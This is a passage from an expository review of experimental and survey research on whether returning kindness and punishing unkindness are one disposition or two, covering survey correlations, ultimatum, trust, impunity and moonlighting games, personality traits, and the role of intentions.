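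The revenge question, which is in both the German panel and the global survey, predicted paid punishment poorly even in Bonn, where the correlation was 0.11 and the question accounted for about 1% of the variation. For Tehran, Kosfeld and Sharafi print two different correlations, −0.17 and 0.06, neither clearly different from zero.

In Tehran, none of the survey questions about negative reciprocity predicted behavior in the games, including the question that described an imaginary game. This is weak evidence against the questions, because Kosfeld and Sharafi calculate that their sample was large enough to reproduce the other Bonn results but not this one. Averaging the two games may also have hidden a link. Students who called themselves willing to punish tended to pay more to punish defectors (a correlation of 0.23), but they did not demand better offers in the ultimatum game (−0.12). Rejecting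 a low offer and punishing a defector may reflect different things, and if so, their average is a poor measure for testing any survey question.

Some decline in the correlation from Bonn to Tehran was to be expected, because Falk and his colleagues tried many questions and kept the ones with the highest correlations. The best of a large batch usually does well partly through luck in that sample. But luck does not explain everything. When Kosfeld and Sharafi searched their own data for the best question, another story about a thank-you present did better than the lost traveller. In it, the respondent needs a doctor abroad and has no cash, and a stranger pays. The size of the present correlated with paid reciprocity at 0.31 in Tehran and 0.20 in Bonn.

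They suggest that driving a lost stranger across town is unusual in Germany, and so a strong sign of kindness, while in Iran people almost expect it. Paying a stranger's medical bill is surprising in both countries. The Tehran students did choose larger presents for the person who paid the bill than for the driver. The reference point is again a problem, because a question set in daily life measures both the respondent's willingness to repay kindness and her view of what counts as kind, and a low score could come from either.

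An imaginary game avoids this because the sums of money are the same everywhere. But the students who said what they would send back in an imaginary trust game played the actual game only a week later, so a high correlation may show only that people give the same answer to the same problem twice. It does not show that they would treat a neighbour the same way.

There is also evidence that survey questions can predict reciprocal behavior. Maximiano (2020), in *Measuring Reciprocity*, gave a questionnaire to people who had just played a gift-exchange game, and measured each worker's reciprocity by how steeply their effort rose with the wage. Direct questions about reciprocal attitudes predicted this measure better than questions about trust, lending or tipping. But the workers answered right after playing, so they may have described what they had just done.

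Dohmen and colleagues had no games to check their German survey answers against, so they relied on an experiment by Fehr and others with 429 German adults. In that experiment, survey questions about trust predicted trusting behaviour. Older and married second movers also sent back more money, just as older and married people in the panel reported more positive reciprocity. These results are reassuring about the questions on positive reciprocity, but they offer no support for those on negative reciprocity, because the experiment used a trust game, which has no option to punish.

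If self-descriptions predict behaviour only weakly, a survey correlation between positive and negative reciprocity mainly reflects how people see themselves.

### The correlation

In the 2005 answers, Dohmen and colleagues found a correlation of 0.024 between the average of the three positive statements and the average of the three negative ones. Each score accounts for less than 0.1% of the variation in the other. They called the result surprising because they had thought both might come from a general tendency to respond in kind.

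Egloff, Richter and Schmukle (2013), in *Need for conclusive evidence that positive and negative reciprocity are unrelated*, addressed a weakness in the laboratory evidence. A small experiment that finds no significant correlation has not shown that the correlation is zero, because the estimate may be too imprecise to rule out a sizeable one. The German panel is large enough to rule one out. With 20,774 people, a correlation of 0.024 has a 95% confidence interval (the range of true values that fit the data reasonably well) from about 0.010 to 0.038.

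The correlation stays small even after correcting for unreliable scores, which can hide a real correlation. With the retest figures, the lowest reliabilities available, the earlier formula can be rearranged to give a true correlation of 0.024 ÷ √(0.42 × 0.64), or about 0.05. The retest involved only 158 people, so its figures are uncertain. If the reliabilities were as low as 0.28 and 0.54, near the bottom of the plausible range, the result would be 0.06. With the original retest figures, the corrected confidence interval runs from about 0.02 to 0.07.

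By the same formula, random error would have reduced a strong true correlation of 0.5 to about 0.26 on these scales, more than ten times the 0.02 that Dohmen and colleagues found. No plausible amount of random error would have reduced 0.5 to 0.02.

A defender of one trait can't easily use the argument about thresholds either. In the games, one weight could determine two yes-or-no choices that were still almost uncorrelated, because nearly everyone chose the same way in one of them. But survey answers show degrees of agreement. If a higher *Y* always led people to agree more strongly with both sets of statements, ranking people by gratitude or by vengefulness would put them in much the same order, wherever the thresholds were.

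The crowding of positive answers at the top of the scale does blur that order. Suppose the true correlation is 0.5, both traits follow a bell curve, and the positive scale is so crude that 60% of people give the top answer and everyone else gives the same lower one. The observed correlation would still be about 0.39. The real scale distinguishes people better than that, so the crowding can't account for a correlation near zero.

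The longer questionnaire gives no sign of a hidden positive correlation. Among Zhang and Zhang's 204 students, the correlation between the two nine-statement scales was −0.19, so the more grateful students were, if anything, slightly less vengeful. The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.32 to −0.05, and correcting for unreliability changes the estimate to about −0.25.

### Biases that could hide a connection

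The correction for unreliability deals only with random error. Two systematic biases also affect these scales, and they work in opposite directions. The habit of agreeing with any statement inflates the correlation, because agreement means more reciprocity in all six German statements. The wish to make a good impression lowers the measured correlation, because it leads some people to overstate their gratitude and understate their appetite for revenge. Nobody can tell from the six answers alone how large either bias is, and the second might hide a real connection between positive and negative reciprocity.

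The wish to look good could hide a shared trait only if it strongly affected people's answers. Suppose a shared trait would by itself produce a correlation of 0.25 between the two scores. To cancel it, the wish to look good would have to account for about a quarter of the variation in each score, and more if the habit of agreeing is also at work. Only about 42% of the variation in positive scores lasts for a few weeks, so the wish to look good would have to account for well over half of that. This is hard to rule out for a question like whether you are prepared to return a favour. But the wish to look good could not cancel a correlation of 0.5, because it would have to account for about half of the variation, more than the 42% that lasts.

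The second candidate is real goodwill. In the earlier worked example, a baseline concern for others made Bob quicker to reward and slower to punish, so differences in goodwill pushed the correlation between the two down. Survey data fit this pattern. Zhang and Zhang report that people in the English sample who scored higher on empathy or fairness were more positively reciprocal (correlations of 0.21 and 0.39, respectively) and less negatively reciprocal (−0.23 and −0.43). Among their own students, general helpfulness correlated at 0.52 with positive reciprocity and −0.46 with negative. Brunell and colleagues found the reverse for students who were comfortable exploiting others, who had lower positive scores (−0.25) and higher negative ones (0.48).

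So the correlation could be near zero because a reciprocity trait pushes it up while goodwill pushes it down. Zhang and Zhang's figures allow a rough test. Holding students' general helpfulness constant raises the correlation between positive and negative reciprocity from −0.19 to about 0.07, or to about 0.17 after correcting all three scales for unreliability. Holding forgiveness constant instead gives 0.03 before any correction.

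These estimates come from one group of 204 students, and each is uncertain by about 0.14 in either direction. They give some support to the view that reciprocity is a single trait, since goodwill does seem to hide a small link between the two kinds. But even the most favourable estimate, 0.17, would leave 97% of the variation in one kind of reciprocity unpredicted by the other.

### Age, gender and religion

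Dohmen and colleagues found that several characteristics, including sex and age, were related to positive and negative reciprocity in opposite directions. They took this as further evidence of two traits, since whatever raised a single trait should raise both scores. At a given age and height, women scored 0.04 points higher than men on the seven-point positive scale and 0.38 points lower on the negative one. Each additional year of age went with 0.003 more points of positive reciprocity and 0.011 fewer of negative reciprocity, so a 70-year-old would score about 0.1 higher and 0.4 lower than a 30-year-old. The published version of the paper, *Homo Reciprocans* (Dohmen, Falk and colleagues, 2009), also linked the two scores to different outcomes at work.

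The patterns are much weaker on the positive side. The standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely scores are spread, is about 0.9 points for the positive scale and 1.5 for the negative. The gender difference is therefore about a quarter of a standard deviation for negative reciprocity and less than a twentieth for positive. The positive difference may be even smaller, because this comparison is between women and men of the same height. Taller people scored higher on positive reciprocity, by 0.003 points per centimetre, and women are on average some 13 centimetres shorter than men, so without the adjustment for height the difference would almost disappear. Dohmen and colleagues also report that the experiment with 429 adults showed no gender difference in returning money.

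The age pattern is hard to interpret for a different reason. Dohmen and colleagues mention accumulated experience, social expectations about how people of a certain age should behave, and biological change as possible explanations, but a single year's survey isn't enough to separate the effects of growing older from those of belonging to an older generation. Someone born in 1935 may have learned different manners from someone born in 1975.

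Age, gender and height do not explain why the two scores are uncorrelated either. Together they account for about 3% of the variation in negative reciprocity and almost none in positive reciprocity. Age and gender push the two scores in opposite directions, but this lowers the correlation by only about 0.01.

Some characteristics did shift both scores the same way. People still at school or university scored 0.2 points lower on each scale than otherwise similar people, which matters when an experiment's subjects are students. They may be less reciprocal, or just more reluctant to agree strongly with statements about themselves.

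Religion was related to negative reciprocity but hardly at all to positive reciprocity. Members of smaller Christian denominations scored 0.37 points lower on negative reciprocity than the comparison group, who were apparently Protestants, and people with no denomination scored 0.19 points higher. On positive reciprocity, both groups were within 0.02 points of the comparison group. The SOEP Companion mentions Christian norms of forgiveness as a reason why someone might always return favours yet refrain from revenge. Zhang and Zhang make a similar point about China, where Confucius taught people to repay kindness with kindness but injury with justice. The German figures are consistent with an influence of Christian teaching, but a survey can't show whether that teaching makes people forgiving or whether forgiving people are more likely to remain Christian.

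## Do people who return kindness in games also punish unkindness?

In the German panel, how grateful people said they were was almost unrelated to how vengeful they said they were. Games measure choices that cost money instead of self-descriptions, but the usual evidence for strong reciprocity doesn't come from testing the same people for both returning kindness and punishing unkindness. *Strong reciprocity, human cooperation, and the enforcement of social norms* (2002) reports that many people cooperate if others treat them fairly, and that many punish those who don't cooperate, even when the person cheated is somebody else. If 60% of people did the first and 60% did the second, the share who did both could be anywhere from 20% to 60%, and would be 36% if the two behaviours were unrelated.

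### One group of people, four games

Yamagishi, Horita and colleagues (2012) made the best-known attempt to measure both returning kindness and punishing unkindness in the same people, in *Rejection of unfair offers in the ultimatum game is no evidence of strong reciprocity*. They used the ultimatum game, the trust game, the prisoner's dilemma and the dictator game to test the assumption that rejecting low offers and returning kindness are inseparable because both express a preference for fairness. In the dictator game, one player decides how to split a sum of money and the other must accept the split. The recipient has done nothing beforehand, so the gift measures baseline generosity. Dictators give away 20% to 30% on average. Up to half keep everything, and about a quarter split the money equally.

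A preference for fairness should affect how people treat others as well as how they react to being treated unfairly. If Bob rejects 2 out of 10 because he thinks the split is unfair, he should hesitate to leave somebody else with 2 out of 10 in the dictator game. So people who reject low offers should give more as dictators, cooperate more in the prisoner's dilemma, and above all be more willing to return money when somebody has trusted them.

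Yamagishi and colleagues found that people who rejected unfair offers were no more inclined than others to repay trust.

They also questioned the participants after the games and concluded from their answers that rejecting an unfair offer is "a tacit strategy for avoiding the imposition of an inferior status". On this reading, accepting 2 out of 10 means agreeing to be treated as the lesser party, and people reject such an offer to protect their standing. They need not care about fairness to others to do this, and wanting to protect their standing gives them no reason to repay a kindness. The reading fits the missing correlation well. But people's later explanations of their own choices are weak evidence of why they made them, so the case for this reading depends mostly on other experiments.

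### What 86 people can show

Egloff and colleagues wrote their letter using the German panel in response to this study, and they point out that its comparison rests on 86 people. If the correlation between rejecting and returning were 0.20 in the population, a study of that size would find a statistically significant correlation only 46% of the time. If it were 0.10, the study would find one 15% of the time. Even if the 86 people had shown a correlation of zero, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.21 to 0.21.

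Egloff and colleagues add that games measure dispositions unreliably, which widens the range. If each game has a reliability of 0.4, a true correlation of 0.5 will show up as about 0.2, and a study of 86 people would miss it more than half the time. An 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.2 requires about 195 people. For a correlation of 0.1, it requires about 780.

Yamagishi (2013) answered in the same journal with *Reply to Egloff et al*. The arithmetic of small samples is not really in dispute, though. The more important question is whether choices in games are noisy enough for the objection to hold.

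Cooperation in one game predicts cooperation in another, which would not happen if choices were mostly noise. Peysakhovich, Nowak and Rand (2014) called this consistency the "cooperative phenotype". *Prosocial Personality Traits Differentially Predict Egalitarianism, Generosity, and Reciprocity in Economic Games*, by Zhao, Ferguson and Smillie, summarises the finding by saying that a person's choices are correlated across cooperative games, and that this pattern is independent of their willingness to punish people who break norms. In a small student project, Brokaw and Garcia (2018) had each participant play every role in four games, and found that gifts in the dictator game strongly predicted how much people returned in the trust game.

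This is probably the best evidence against the noise objection, since noise would have to weaken the link between cooperating and punishing without weakening the links among different ways of cooperating. Noise could still do this to some extent, because giving money away in a dictator game and sending it back in a trust game are nearly the same act, while rejecting an offer is a different one and may be noisier. Experimenters can reduce the noise by asking each person to respond to more low offers. If responses to any two low offers have a correlation of only 0.2, the average of ten responses has a reliability of 0.71 by the formula used earlier for questionnaires.

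### Kidney donors in the ultimatum game

Economists often call rejecting an unfair offer "altruistic punishment", arguing that the rejecter pays to make the proposer offer the next person a fairer deal. If the name is right, unusually altruistic people should reject more often. Brethel-Haurwitz, Stoycos and colleagues (2016) tested this in *Is costly punishment altruistic?*, collecting many responses from each of 16 people who had given a kidney to a stranger and 28 similar people who had not.

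Every participant was the second mover in 24 one-off ultimatum games. The offers were 45%, 30% or 20% of the sum, and the researchers varied the sum so that a low share did not always mean little money. They paid participants for two games picked at random, up to $12.

The donors and the others rejected offers at about the same rate. Fewer of the donors had finished a four-year degree, and better-educated people were less likely to reject the 20% offers. When the researchers adjusted for education, the donors appeared somewhat less willing than the others to reject such offers, but no direct comparison at any one level of offer was statistically significant. With only sixteen donors, the study could not reliably detect a difference smaller than about 0.9 standard deviations, so it excludes a large difference between the groups but not a moderate one. Donating a kidney to a stranger is also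 not reciprocity, because the stranger has done nothing to earn it, so the study compares punishment with baseline generosity.

One result in the study does point towards a link. Participants filled in a 20-item questionnaire about everyday helpfulness, such as holding doors open or letting someone go ahead in a queue. Those who scored above the median rejected more of the 30% offers than those who scored below it, but the two groups did not differ on the 20% offers.

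Brethel-Haurwitz and colleagues explain this by conformity. They asked a separate group of 100 people online how often various acts occur and how often they should occur in an ideal world. On the second question, everyday kindnesses averaged 3.95 and costly punishment 3.78, while giving a kidney to a stranger averaged only 2.94. So a person who likes to do what others approve of will hold doors and also turn down stingy offers. Conformity would then be a common cause of kindness and punishment, though not the one that strong reciprocity proposes. The finding is also modest, because it comes from 44 people and the kidney donors did not differ from the rest on the questionnaire. Yamagishi and colleagues, who compared one kind of behavior with another, found no such link.

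### Refusing when refusal harms nobody

The correlation could also be missing because rejecting unfair offers measures something other than negative reciprocity. Yamagishi and colleagues had already given reason to think so in *The private rejection of unfair offers and emotional commitment* (2009). They used the impunity game, which is the same as the ultimatum game except that the proposer keeps her share even if the offer is rejected. If Ann offers Bob 2 out of 10 and he refuses, he gets nothing and she still gets 8.

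Both of the main theories predict that nobody will refuse. In a theory of reciprocity, Bob wants to reduce Ann's payoff, but if he refuses, she still gets 8 and he loses 2. In Fehr and Schmidt's theory of inequity aversion, accepting is worth 2 − 6α to him and refusing is worth −8α, because refusing leaves him 8 behind instead of 6. Accepting is therefore better for any α.

Between 30% and 40% of second movers who faced an unfair offer refused it anyway, compared with 60% to 70% in the standard ultimatum game. Yamagishi and colleagues then tried a private version, in which the proposer never learned of the refusal, so refusing could not even convey anger. About as many people refused as before.

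These people were not reciprocating under the definition of negative reciprocity used here, because they neither harmed the proposer nor withdrew any benefit from her. If the people who refuse in the impunity game would also refuse in the ultimatum game, roughly half of all ultimatum rejections come from people who would have refused even if it did nothing to the other player. Counting every rejection as punishment would then greatly overstate how often people punish.

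The 2009 paper uses the term "emotional commitment" in its title to explain why people give up money to reject unfair offers even in private. Someone who gets angry enough to refuse insulting offers whatever it costs him will receive fewer of them over a lifetime, because people learn not to make them. The anger works as a threat only if it persists when refusing is pointless, so it also operates in a laboratory where nobody is watching. *Rejection of unfair offers can be driven by negative emotions* (2012) followed up with modified anonymous games and supported the view that emotion is enough to produce rejection. *The interpersonal effects of emotion on rejection of severely unfair ultimatum proposal* reports that other negotiation research connects rejecting unfair offers with anger, aggression and escalating conflict.

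Anger can't fully explain rejections, however, because the rejection rate falls by about half when refusing no longer costs the proposer anything, so many people evidently do care what their refusal does. *Social preferences trump emotions in human responses to unfair offers* likewise argues that when preferences and emotions conflict, preferences decide the choice. Some evidence also suggests that refusal is not always impulsive. Among the more helpful half of the participants in the kidney study, those who took longer over the 30% offers were more likely to reject them (a correlation of 0.47, from 22 people). This is the opposite of the pattern expected under the hypothesis in Kassner's dissertation *Willing and able to reciprocate*, which is that people return unkindness automatically, and return kindness when they have the attention to spare and want to be helpful.

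Other evidence also supports the status reading. PsyPost, a psychology news site, reports on three experiments with 988 participants in China, in which people with higher family incomes were more likely to refuse unfair offers. Giving participants a small sum of money beforehand had the same effect. The income result could be partly because 2 yuan matters less to someone who is well off. But wealthier participants also agreed more strongly that they were entitled to better outcomes than others, and this sense of entitlement predicted refusal. They were no more likely than others to say they felt responsible for enforcing fairness. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that people refuse in order to defend a norm, and it also fits poorly with the conformity that Brethel-Haurwitz and colleagues found. Different people probably refuse for different reasons.

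Spite can also lead people to reject low offers, since some people like to see others do worse even when they haven't been provoked. In joy-of-destruction games, participants chose to reduce another player's earnings in almost 40% of their hidden decisions, at no benefit to themselves. *Short- and long-run goals in ultimatum bargaining* links spiteful rejection to impatience. When a spiteful person rejects an offer of 2 out of 10, the choice looks the same as that of someone repaying an injury.

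### How each motive would change the correlation

These motives matter when testing whether reciprocity is one trait or two, because some raise the correlation between rejecting low offers and returning trust and others lower it.

| Why the person rejects a low offer | What the same person does when trusted | Effect on the correlation |
|---|---|---|
| One weight for both kinds of reciprocity | Returns money | Raises it |
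| Dislike of unequal splits | Returns money, to even things out | Raises it |
| Cares little about small sums | Returns money more readily | Raises it |
| Defence of status | Could do either | Moves it towards zero |
| Spite | Keeps the money | Lowers it |

Yamagishi and colleagues found no positive correlation between returning money and rejecting low offers. Critics often object that rejection may come from a dislike of inequality and not from reciprocity, but this is a weak objection to Yamagishi's conclusion. Fehr and Schmidt's theory of inequity aversion, like the one-weight theory, implies that people who return money also reject low offers, so inequity aversion would also have produced a positive correlation.

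Differences in how much people care about money have a similar effect, since a student who cares little about it will find it easy both to reject an offer of 2 and to give back 10.

The status motive is a more serious problem. It could hide a single reciprocity trait because some people would reject offers for unrelated reasons. To estimate roughly how much it would hide, suppose 65% of people reject an unfair offer and half of all people return money when trusted. In the first version, one weight decides both choices for everyone. In the second, 35% of people reject out of pride whatever their weight, and the weight decides only for the rest. In either version, people may also slip and choose the opposite of what they normally would.

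| Share of choices that are slips | One weight decides every rejection | 35% of people reject out of pride |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.73 | 0.63 |
| One in ten | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| One in five | 0.26 | 0.22 |

Pride lowers the expected correlation slightly, and slips lower it much more. A study of 86 people would almost certainly have detected a correlation of 0.40, but it would have detected one of 0.26 about two-thirds of the time and one of 0.22 about half the time. So a defender of the one-weight theory has to suppose that people choose against their own inclinations about a fifth of the time, and that Yamagishi's sample was also somewhat unlucky. That is possible, but it would be harder to maintain if each person had made many choices.

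Spite gives the defender of a single trait a stronger argument, because it can cancel a positive correlation rather than only weaken it. If a population contains both reciprocators, who reject low offers and return money, and spiteful people, who reject low offers and keep the money, the two groups could balance. The correlation between the two standard games would then be zero even though reciprocity is a single trait.

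### What returning money measures

Second movers who return money in the trust game may simply be generous, and personality research that Zhao and colleagues describe supports this suspicion. One of the six factors in the HEXACO model of personality is "honesty-humility", a tendency to be sincere, modest and fair. People high in honesty-humility return more in the trust game, but they do so whether the first mover trusted them a lot or a little, which looks like unconditional kindness. Brokaw and Garcia's finding that gifts in the dictator game predict returns in the trust game fits the same interpretation. Malmendier and colleagues suggest that people may also return money because they feel social pressure to do so, not because they care about the person who trusted them.

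The standard comparison therefore uses a measure of negative reciprocity that also reflects pride and spite, and a measure of positive reciprocity that also reflects generosity. The correlation between them is only indirect evidence of how the two kinds of reciprocity are related.

Other personality findings show why the mixtures should be unrelated, or even opposed. The most common model of personality, the Big Five, has a factor called agreeableness, which covers altruism and cooperation. Agreeable people return more in the trust game and accept more unfair offers in the ultimatum game. In questionnaires, agreeable and conscientious people likewise describe themselves as higher in positive reciprocity and lower in negative reciprocity, while people prone to negative emotion report more negative reciprocity. Agreeableness in the games is thus the counterpart of the goodwill that seemed to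 hide a small link in the surveys.

The HEXACO personality model divides traits differently, in a way that comes close to the distinction between positive and negative reciprocity. Honesty-humility is "active cooperation", the tendency not to exploit people when one could. Agreeableness, which in HEXACO means patience and forgiveness, is "reactive cooperation", the tendency to keep cooperating with people who have behaved badly. Honesty-humility predicts how much people return in the trust game, and agreeableness predicts acceptance of unfair offers. Studies of cheating, crime and revenge have also found differences between the two factors.

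This is independent evidence for two traits, because researchers derived the HEXACO factors from the words people use to describe one another in several languages, not to fit an economic theory. The evidence is limited, though, because a low HEXACO agreeableness score means that someone loses patience easily, and an impatient person may be quick to punish without particularly wishing to repay people as they deserve.

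### Measuring each response against a baseline

Zhao and colleagues compared responses to help and harm with a baseline, using six versions of the dictator game and samples of 304 and 256 adults from the general public. In half the games, whatever the participant gave came out of her own share. In the other half, her payoff was fixed and she chose only how much the partner would get. Some games had no history, and others followed a decision by the partner that had helped or hurt her.

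People gave more when giving cost them nothing, and more still to a partner who had helped them. Honesty-humility predicted costly gifts but not free ones. Irritable and anger-prone people gave less than others when giving was free but just as much when it was costly, which suggests that temper affects people's willingness to see others do well. Only the "politeness" side of Big Five agreeableness, which covers good manners, respect for norms and restraint of aggressive impulses, was associated with more giving across all the games. Compassion, the other side of agreeableness, had no such broad effect.

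If politeness makes people give more both to those who helped them and to those who hurt them, it raises their general level of giving, not their reciprocity. Comparing each response with the baseline removes this effect. But the comparison creates another problem, which would mislead an experimenter testing whether the two responses go together.

Let *B* be what someone gives to a partner with no history, *H* what she gives to one who helped, and *U* what she gives to one who hurt her. The natural scores are

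positive reciprocity = *H* − *B*, and negative reciprocity = *B* − *U*.

The baseline gift, *B*, appears in the scores for both positive and negative reciprocity, with opposite signs. If a player happens to give a little too much in the baseline game, her positive reciprocity looks too small and her negative reciprocity too large. If people did not differ at all in reciprocity, and the three gifts varied only through independent random errors of the same size, the two scores would have a correlation of −0.5. An experimenter could wrongly conclude that people who return kindness tend not to punish unkindness. Measuring the baseline twice and using one measurement for each score avoids this problem.

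### Roles, stakes and partners who can leave

The second mover's position also differs between the two games. In the ultimatum game, she gives up only a small amount by refusing an insulting offer. In the trust game, she holds a large sum and decides how much to give back, so her position is closer to a dictator's. Hashimoto and colleagues (2022) describe an earlier experiment by Yamagishi's group in which participants who preferred to be the dictator behaved consistently across games. Those who preferred to be the recipient were less consistent and gave away more money. Yamagishi's group inferred that personal preferences guide the first type and that something else, perhaps strategic calculation, guides the second.

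If that is right, a person's choices reveal a stable disposition only in some roles and only for some people, and correlations across games would understate how consistent people are. But the objection applies equally to games that measure cooperation, and behaviour does correlate across those games even though people's roles change.

Circumstances can also move the two responses in opposite directions, even in someone with a single disposition. Arai and colleagues (2022) started from the idea that people adjust their reciprocity to how easily a partner could find somebody else. When a partner can easily do so, punishing him risks driving him away, and being known as a good partner is worth more. People who think others have more options should therefore be less inclined to punish and more inclined to reward.

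Arai and colleagues tested this by having people in the United States and Japan play a trust game in which the first mover could punish a second mover who returned too little. As predicted, second movers who thought that people around them could easily change partners returned a larger share of the money (standardised coefficient 0.27). Japanese second movers returned more than American ones, with 30% sending back at least 60% of the tripled sum, compared with 13% in the United States.

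The first movers punished and the second movers returned kindness, so the study cannot show whether the same person does both. It does suggest another reason a correlation might disappear, which is that people differ in how easily they think others can find new partners. Those differences would weaken the correlation between rewarding and punishing. An experimenter could measure that belief with a few questions and control for it, as one can with goodwill in the surveys.

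### How close to zero?

Yamagishi's experiments put only a rough bound on the correlation between the dispositions that the two games measure. In the most favourable case, where the observed correlation among 86 people is exactly zero, the upper end of the confidence interval is 0.21. That corresponds to a true correlation of about 0.42 if each game has a reliability of 0.5, or about 0.30 if each has a reliability of 0.7. On their own, the games make a strong link unlikely, but a modest positive or negative one remains quite possible.

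Two other pieces of evidence narrow the range. Peysakhovich, Nowak and Rand found that punishment was independent of cooperation even though different kinds of cooperation were correlated with each other, which suggests that noise in the games doesn't fully explain the missing correlation. The German survey, with its much larger sample, puts the correlation between self-reported positive and negative reciprocity at about 0.05 after correction. Both measures are imperfect, since the first concerns cooperation in general and the second relies on what people say about themselves. But their weaknesses are different, and both suggest a correlation near zero. Taken together, the evidence is compatible with a true correlation of 0.2 but very hard to reconcile with one of 0.5 or more.

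A larger correlation would most likely turn up in an experiment with a better measure of punishment than rejected offers. Participants could pay to reduce the earnings of someone who had treated them badly, and of someone who had done nothing, which would reveal any spite. The experimenter would record two separate baselines and several choices of each kind. If this raised the reliability of both scores to 0.8 and the observed correlation were zero, about 600 participants would be enough to rule out a true correlation above 0.1. With reliabilities of 0.5, the experiment would need more than 1,500.

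## Is the response to unkindness stronger, and does it depend more on intentions?

The trust game and the ultimatum game differ in their roles, sums and prices, so comparing them is a poor test of whether people repay injuries more readily than favours. In the moonlighting game, the same second mover can either reward or punish the first mover.

### The moonlighting game

Abbink, Irlenbusch and Renner (1999) named the game in *The Moonlighting Game* after a labourer who works illegally for cash. He can disappear with the money his employer gave him for materials, or do the job and hope that she pays him. Neither can take the other to court without getting into trouble too.

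Both players start with 12 talers, each worth half a German mark. The first mover can take up to 6 talers from the second mover or give her up to 6, and the experimenters triple whatever he gives. She can then send back up to 18 talers or spend up to 6 to punish him, with each taler spent removing 3 of his. The 120 participants, most of them students in Bonn, each played once, against a stranger in another building. Helpers passed on the decisions by telephone, and the players used pseudonyms so that even the experimenters could not tell who made which decision. In 28 of the 60 pairs, the second mover could first propose a non-binding agreement.

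Of the 11 second movers who lost money to a taker, 10 punished him. Abbink and colleagues left out a twelfth, who gave the taker everything she had left. Second movers spent more on punishment when the taker had taken more (rank correlation 0.87), and most of them spent enough to leave both players with about the same amount. For example, a second mover who has lost 4 talers can equalize the payoffs by spending another 4, which leaves each player with 4.

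Responses to kindness were more mixed. Of the 23 second movers who received the largest possible gift, 7 kept all of it, and about half sent back enough to equalise. Four of the seven had earlier proposed an agreement under which they would return at least that much, so they almost certainly understood what the first mover hoped for. On average, takers finished with about 5 talers and givers with about 12, so taking lost money and giving roughly broke even.

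Abbink and colleagues concluded that people feel retribution to be much more compelling than positive reciprocity. Second movers punished 10 of 11 takers and rewarded 16 of 23 givers. With so few takers, a gap this large would turn up by chance more than a fifth of the time even if second movers were equally ready to respond to both kinds of act. The amounts are better evidence. Punishers closely matched their spending to the size of the theft, while people who had received the same gift returned anything from nothing to an equal share.

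### When is a kindness as large as an unkindness?

To say that people respond more strongly to unkindness than to kindness, one has to compare acts of equal size, which is hard to do in the moonlighting game. If the first mover takes 6 talers, the second mover loses 6, but if the first mover gives 6, the second mover gains 18. A taler the second mover spends on punishment also changes the first mover's payoff three times as much as a taler sent back. Equalizing their payoffs costs the second mover 6 talers after the largest theft and 12 after the largest gift.

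The earlier one-weight formula, in which *Y* is Bob's sensitivity to reciprocity and *k* is the kindness he perceives, shows how much depends on the reference point. The second mover has between 6 and 30 talers after the first move, and she might judge the first mover against the midpoint, 18, or against the 12 she started with. Dividing the difference between what she has and the reference point by the range of 24 gives *k*, and *Y* must then exceed the following thresholds.

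| Standard of comparison | *k* after he takes 6 | Punish if *Y* exceeds | *k* after he gives 6 | Return money if *Y* exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Midpoint (18 talers) | −0.5 | 0.67 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Starting sum (12 talers) | −0.25 | 1.33 | 0.75 | 1.33 |

A single weight predicts that more people will punish than return money if the standard is the midpoint, and that the two will be equally common if the standard is the starting sum. In fact, more people punished than returned money.

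The data fit the starting sum better than the midpoint as the standard for judging kindness. Most second movers gave something up after the largest gift, which by the midpoint standard requires a *Y* above 2. By the same standard, doing nothing is unkind, and anyone with a *Y* above 1.33 should have punished it. But six first movers neither gave nor took, and all of their partners left them alone. A defender of the single weight therefore needs another explanation for why punishment was more common, and loss aversion would provide one. If losing a taler feels twice as bad as gaining one feels good, the theft counts double and the threshold for punishing it drops back to 0.67. The asymmetry would then come from how people perceive the act, and their readiness to repay it could be the same in both directions.

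Inequity aversion fits these results just as well, without any role for kindness. Each taler the second mover spends, whether to punish or to return money, narrows the gap between the players by two. Under Fehr and Schmidt's formula, she punishes if her dislike of being behind, α, is above a half, and returns money if her dislike of being ahead, β, is above a half. Because Fehr and Schmidt assume that β is never larger than α, punishment should be at least as common as reward. They also predict that she will do nothing if the first mover did nothing, since the two are already equal. The moonlighting game alone therefore can't show that people were responding to how they had been treated.

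### Leaving the first move to chance

To find out whether intentions matter, an experimenter can compare a partner's deliberate choice with the same outcome drawn at random. In one version, the first mover decides. In the other, a die or a roulette wheel decides for him, and the second mover knows it. The payoffs she faces are identical, but in the second version she has nobody to thank or blame. Her response then splits into two parts:

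outcome effect = response when chance chose − response when nothing happened,

intention effect = response when the partner chose − response when chance chose.

Inequity aversion can explain only an effect of outcomes, and a pure theory of intentions can explain only an effect of intentions, but a person can show both effects.

Sally Blount applied this method to unkindness in 1995, using the ultimatum game. According to *The Development of Theory of Mind and Positive and Negative Reciprocity*, some participants received offers from a proposer who stood to profit, some from a neutral third party, and some from a roulette wheel. People rejected unfair offers significantly more often when the proposer had made them.

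Armin Falk, Ernst Fehr and Urs Fischbacher (2008) tested both kinds of reciprocity in a moonlighting game in which either a person or dice made the first move. When a person made it, second movers rewarded generosity and punished selfishness. It is less clear how much of this remained when the dice decided. According to the review of earlier work in *The Development of Theory of Mind and Positive and Negative Reciprocity*, second movers in that case showed no reciprocity of either kind. Malmendier and colleagues cite the same experiment, together with Blount's, as evidence that both intentions and outcomes are needed to explain behaviour. On either account, intentions matter a good deal for both rewarding and punishing, so neither kind of reciprocity is merely a preference for equal payoffs.

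In *Hurting Hurts More Than Helping Helps*, Offerman (2002) used what he called the hot response game to test whether intentions matter more in responses to hurtful choices or to helpful ones. Second movers were 67% more likely to respond in kind to a hurtful choice if it was intentional than if it was not. For helpful choices, intention made them only 25% more likely to do so. Despite the paper's title, these figures measure how much intention adds to each response, not whether people repay hurt more strongly than help.

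The effect of intentions on responses to helpful choices can be small simply because many people share a windfall with whoever is around. Someone who would have sent money back after a lucky draw cannot become much more likely to do so when she learns that her partner meant well. Hardly anyone pays to harm a stranger because of bad luck, so intentions have more room to affect responses to harmful choices. The earlier finding that generous people return money in the trust game whether or not the first mover trusted them much fits this explanation.

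Offerman's explanation is a self-serving style of attribution, in which people tend to credit themselves for what goes well and blame others for what goes badly. Such a person sees a kindness partly as her due and an injury as entirely the other person's doing. Haupt and Uske (2010) describe a related bias in impartial observers. Building on experiments by the philosopher Joshua Knobe, they argue that observers are more likely to regard a side effect as intentional if it is bad than if it is good, and that people therefore punish those who cause bad side effects more severely than they reward those who cause good ones. Either bias could make someone who gives the same weight to kindness and unkindness respond to them unequally, because she would perceive more intention behind harm than behind help.

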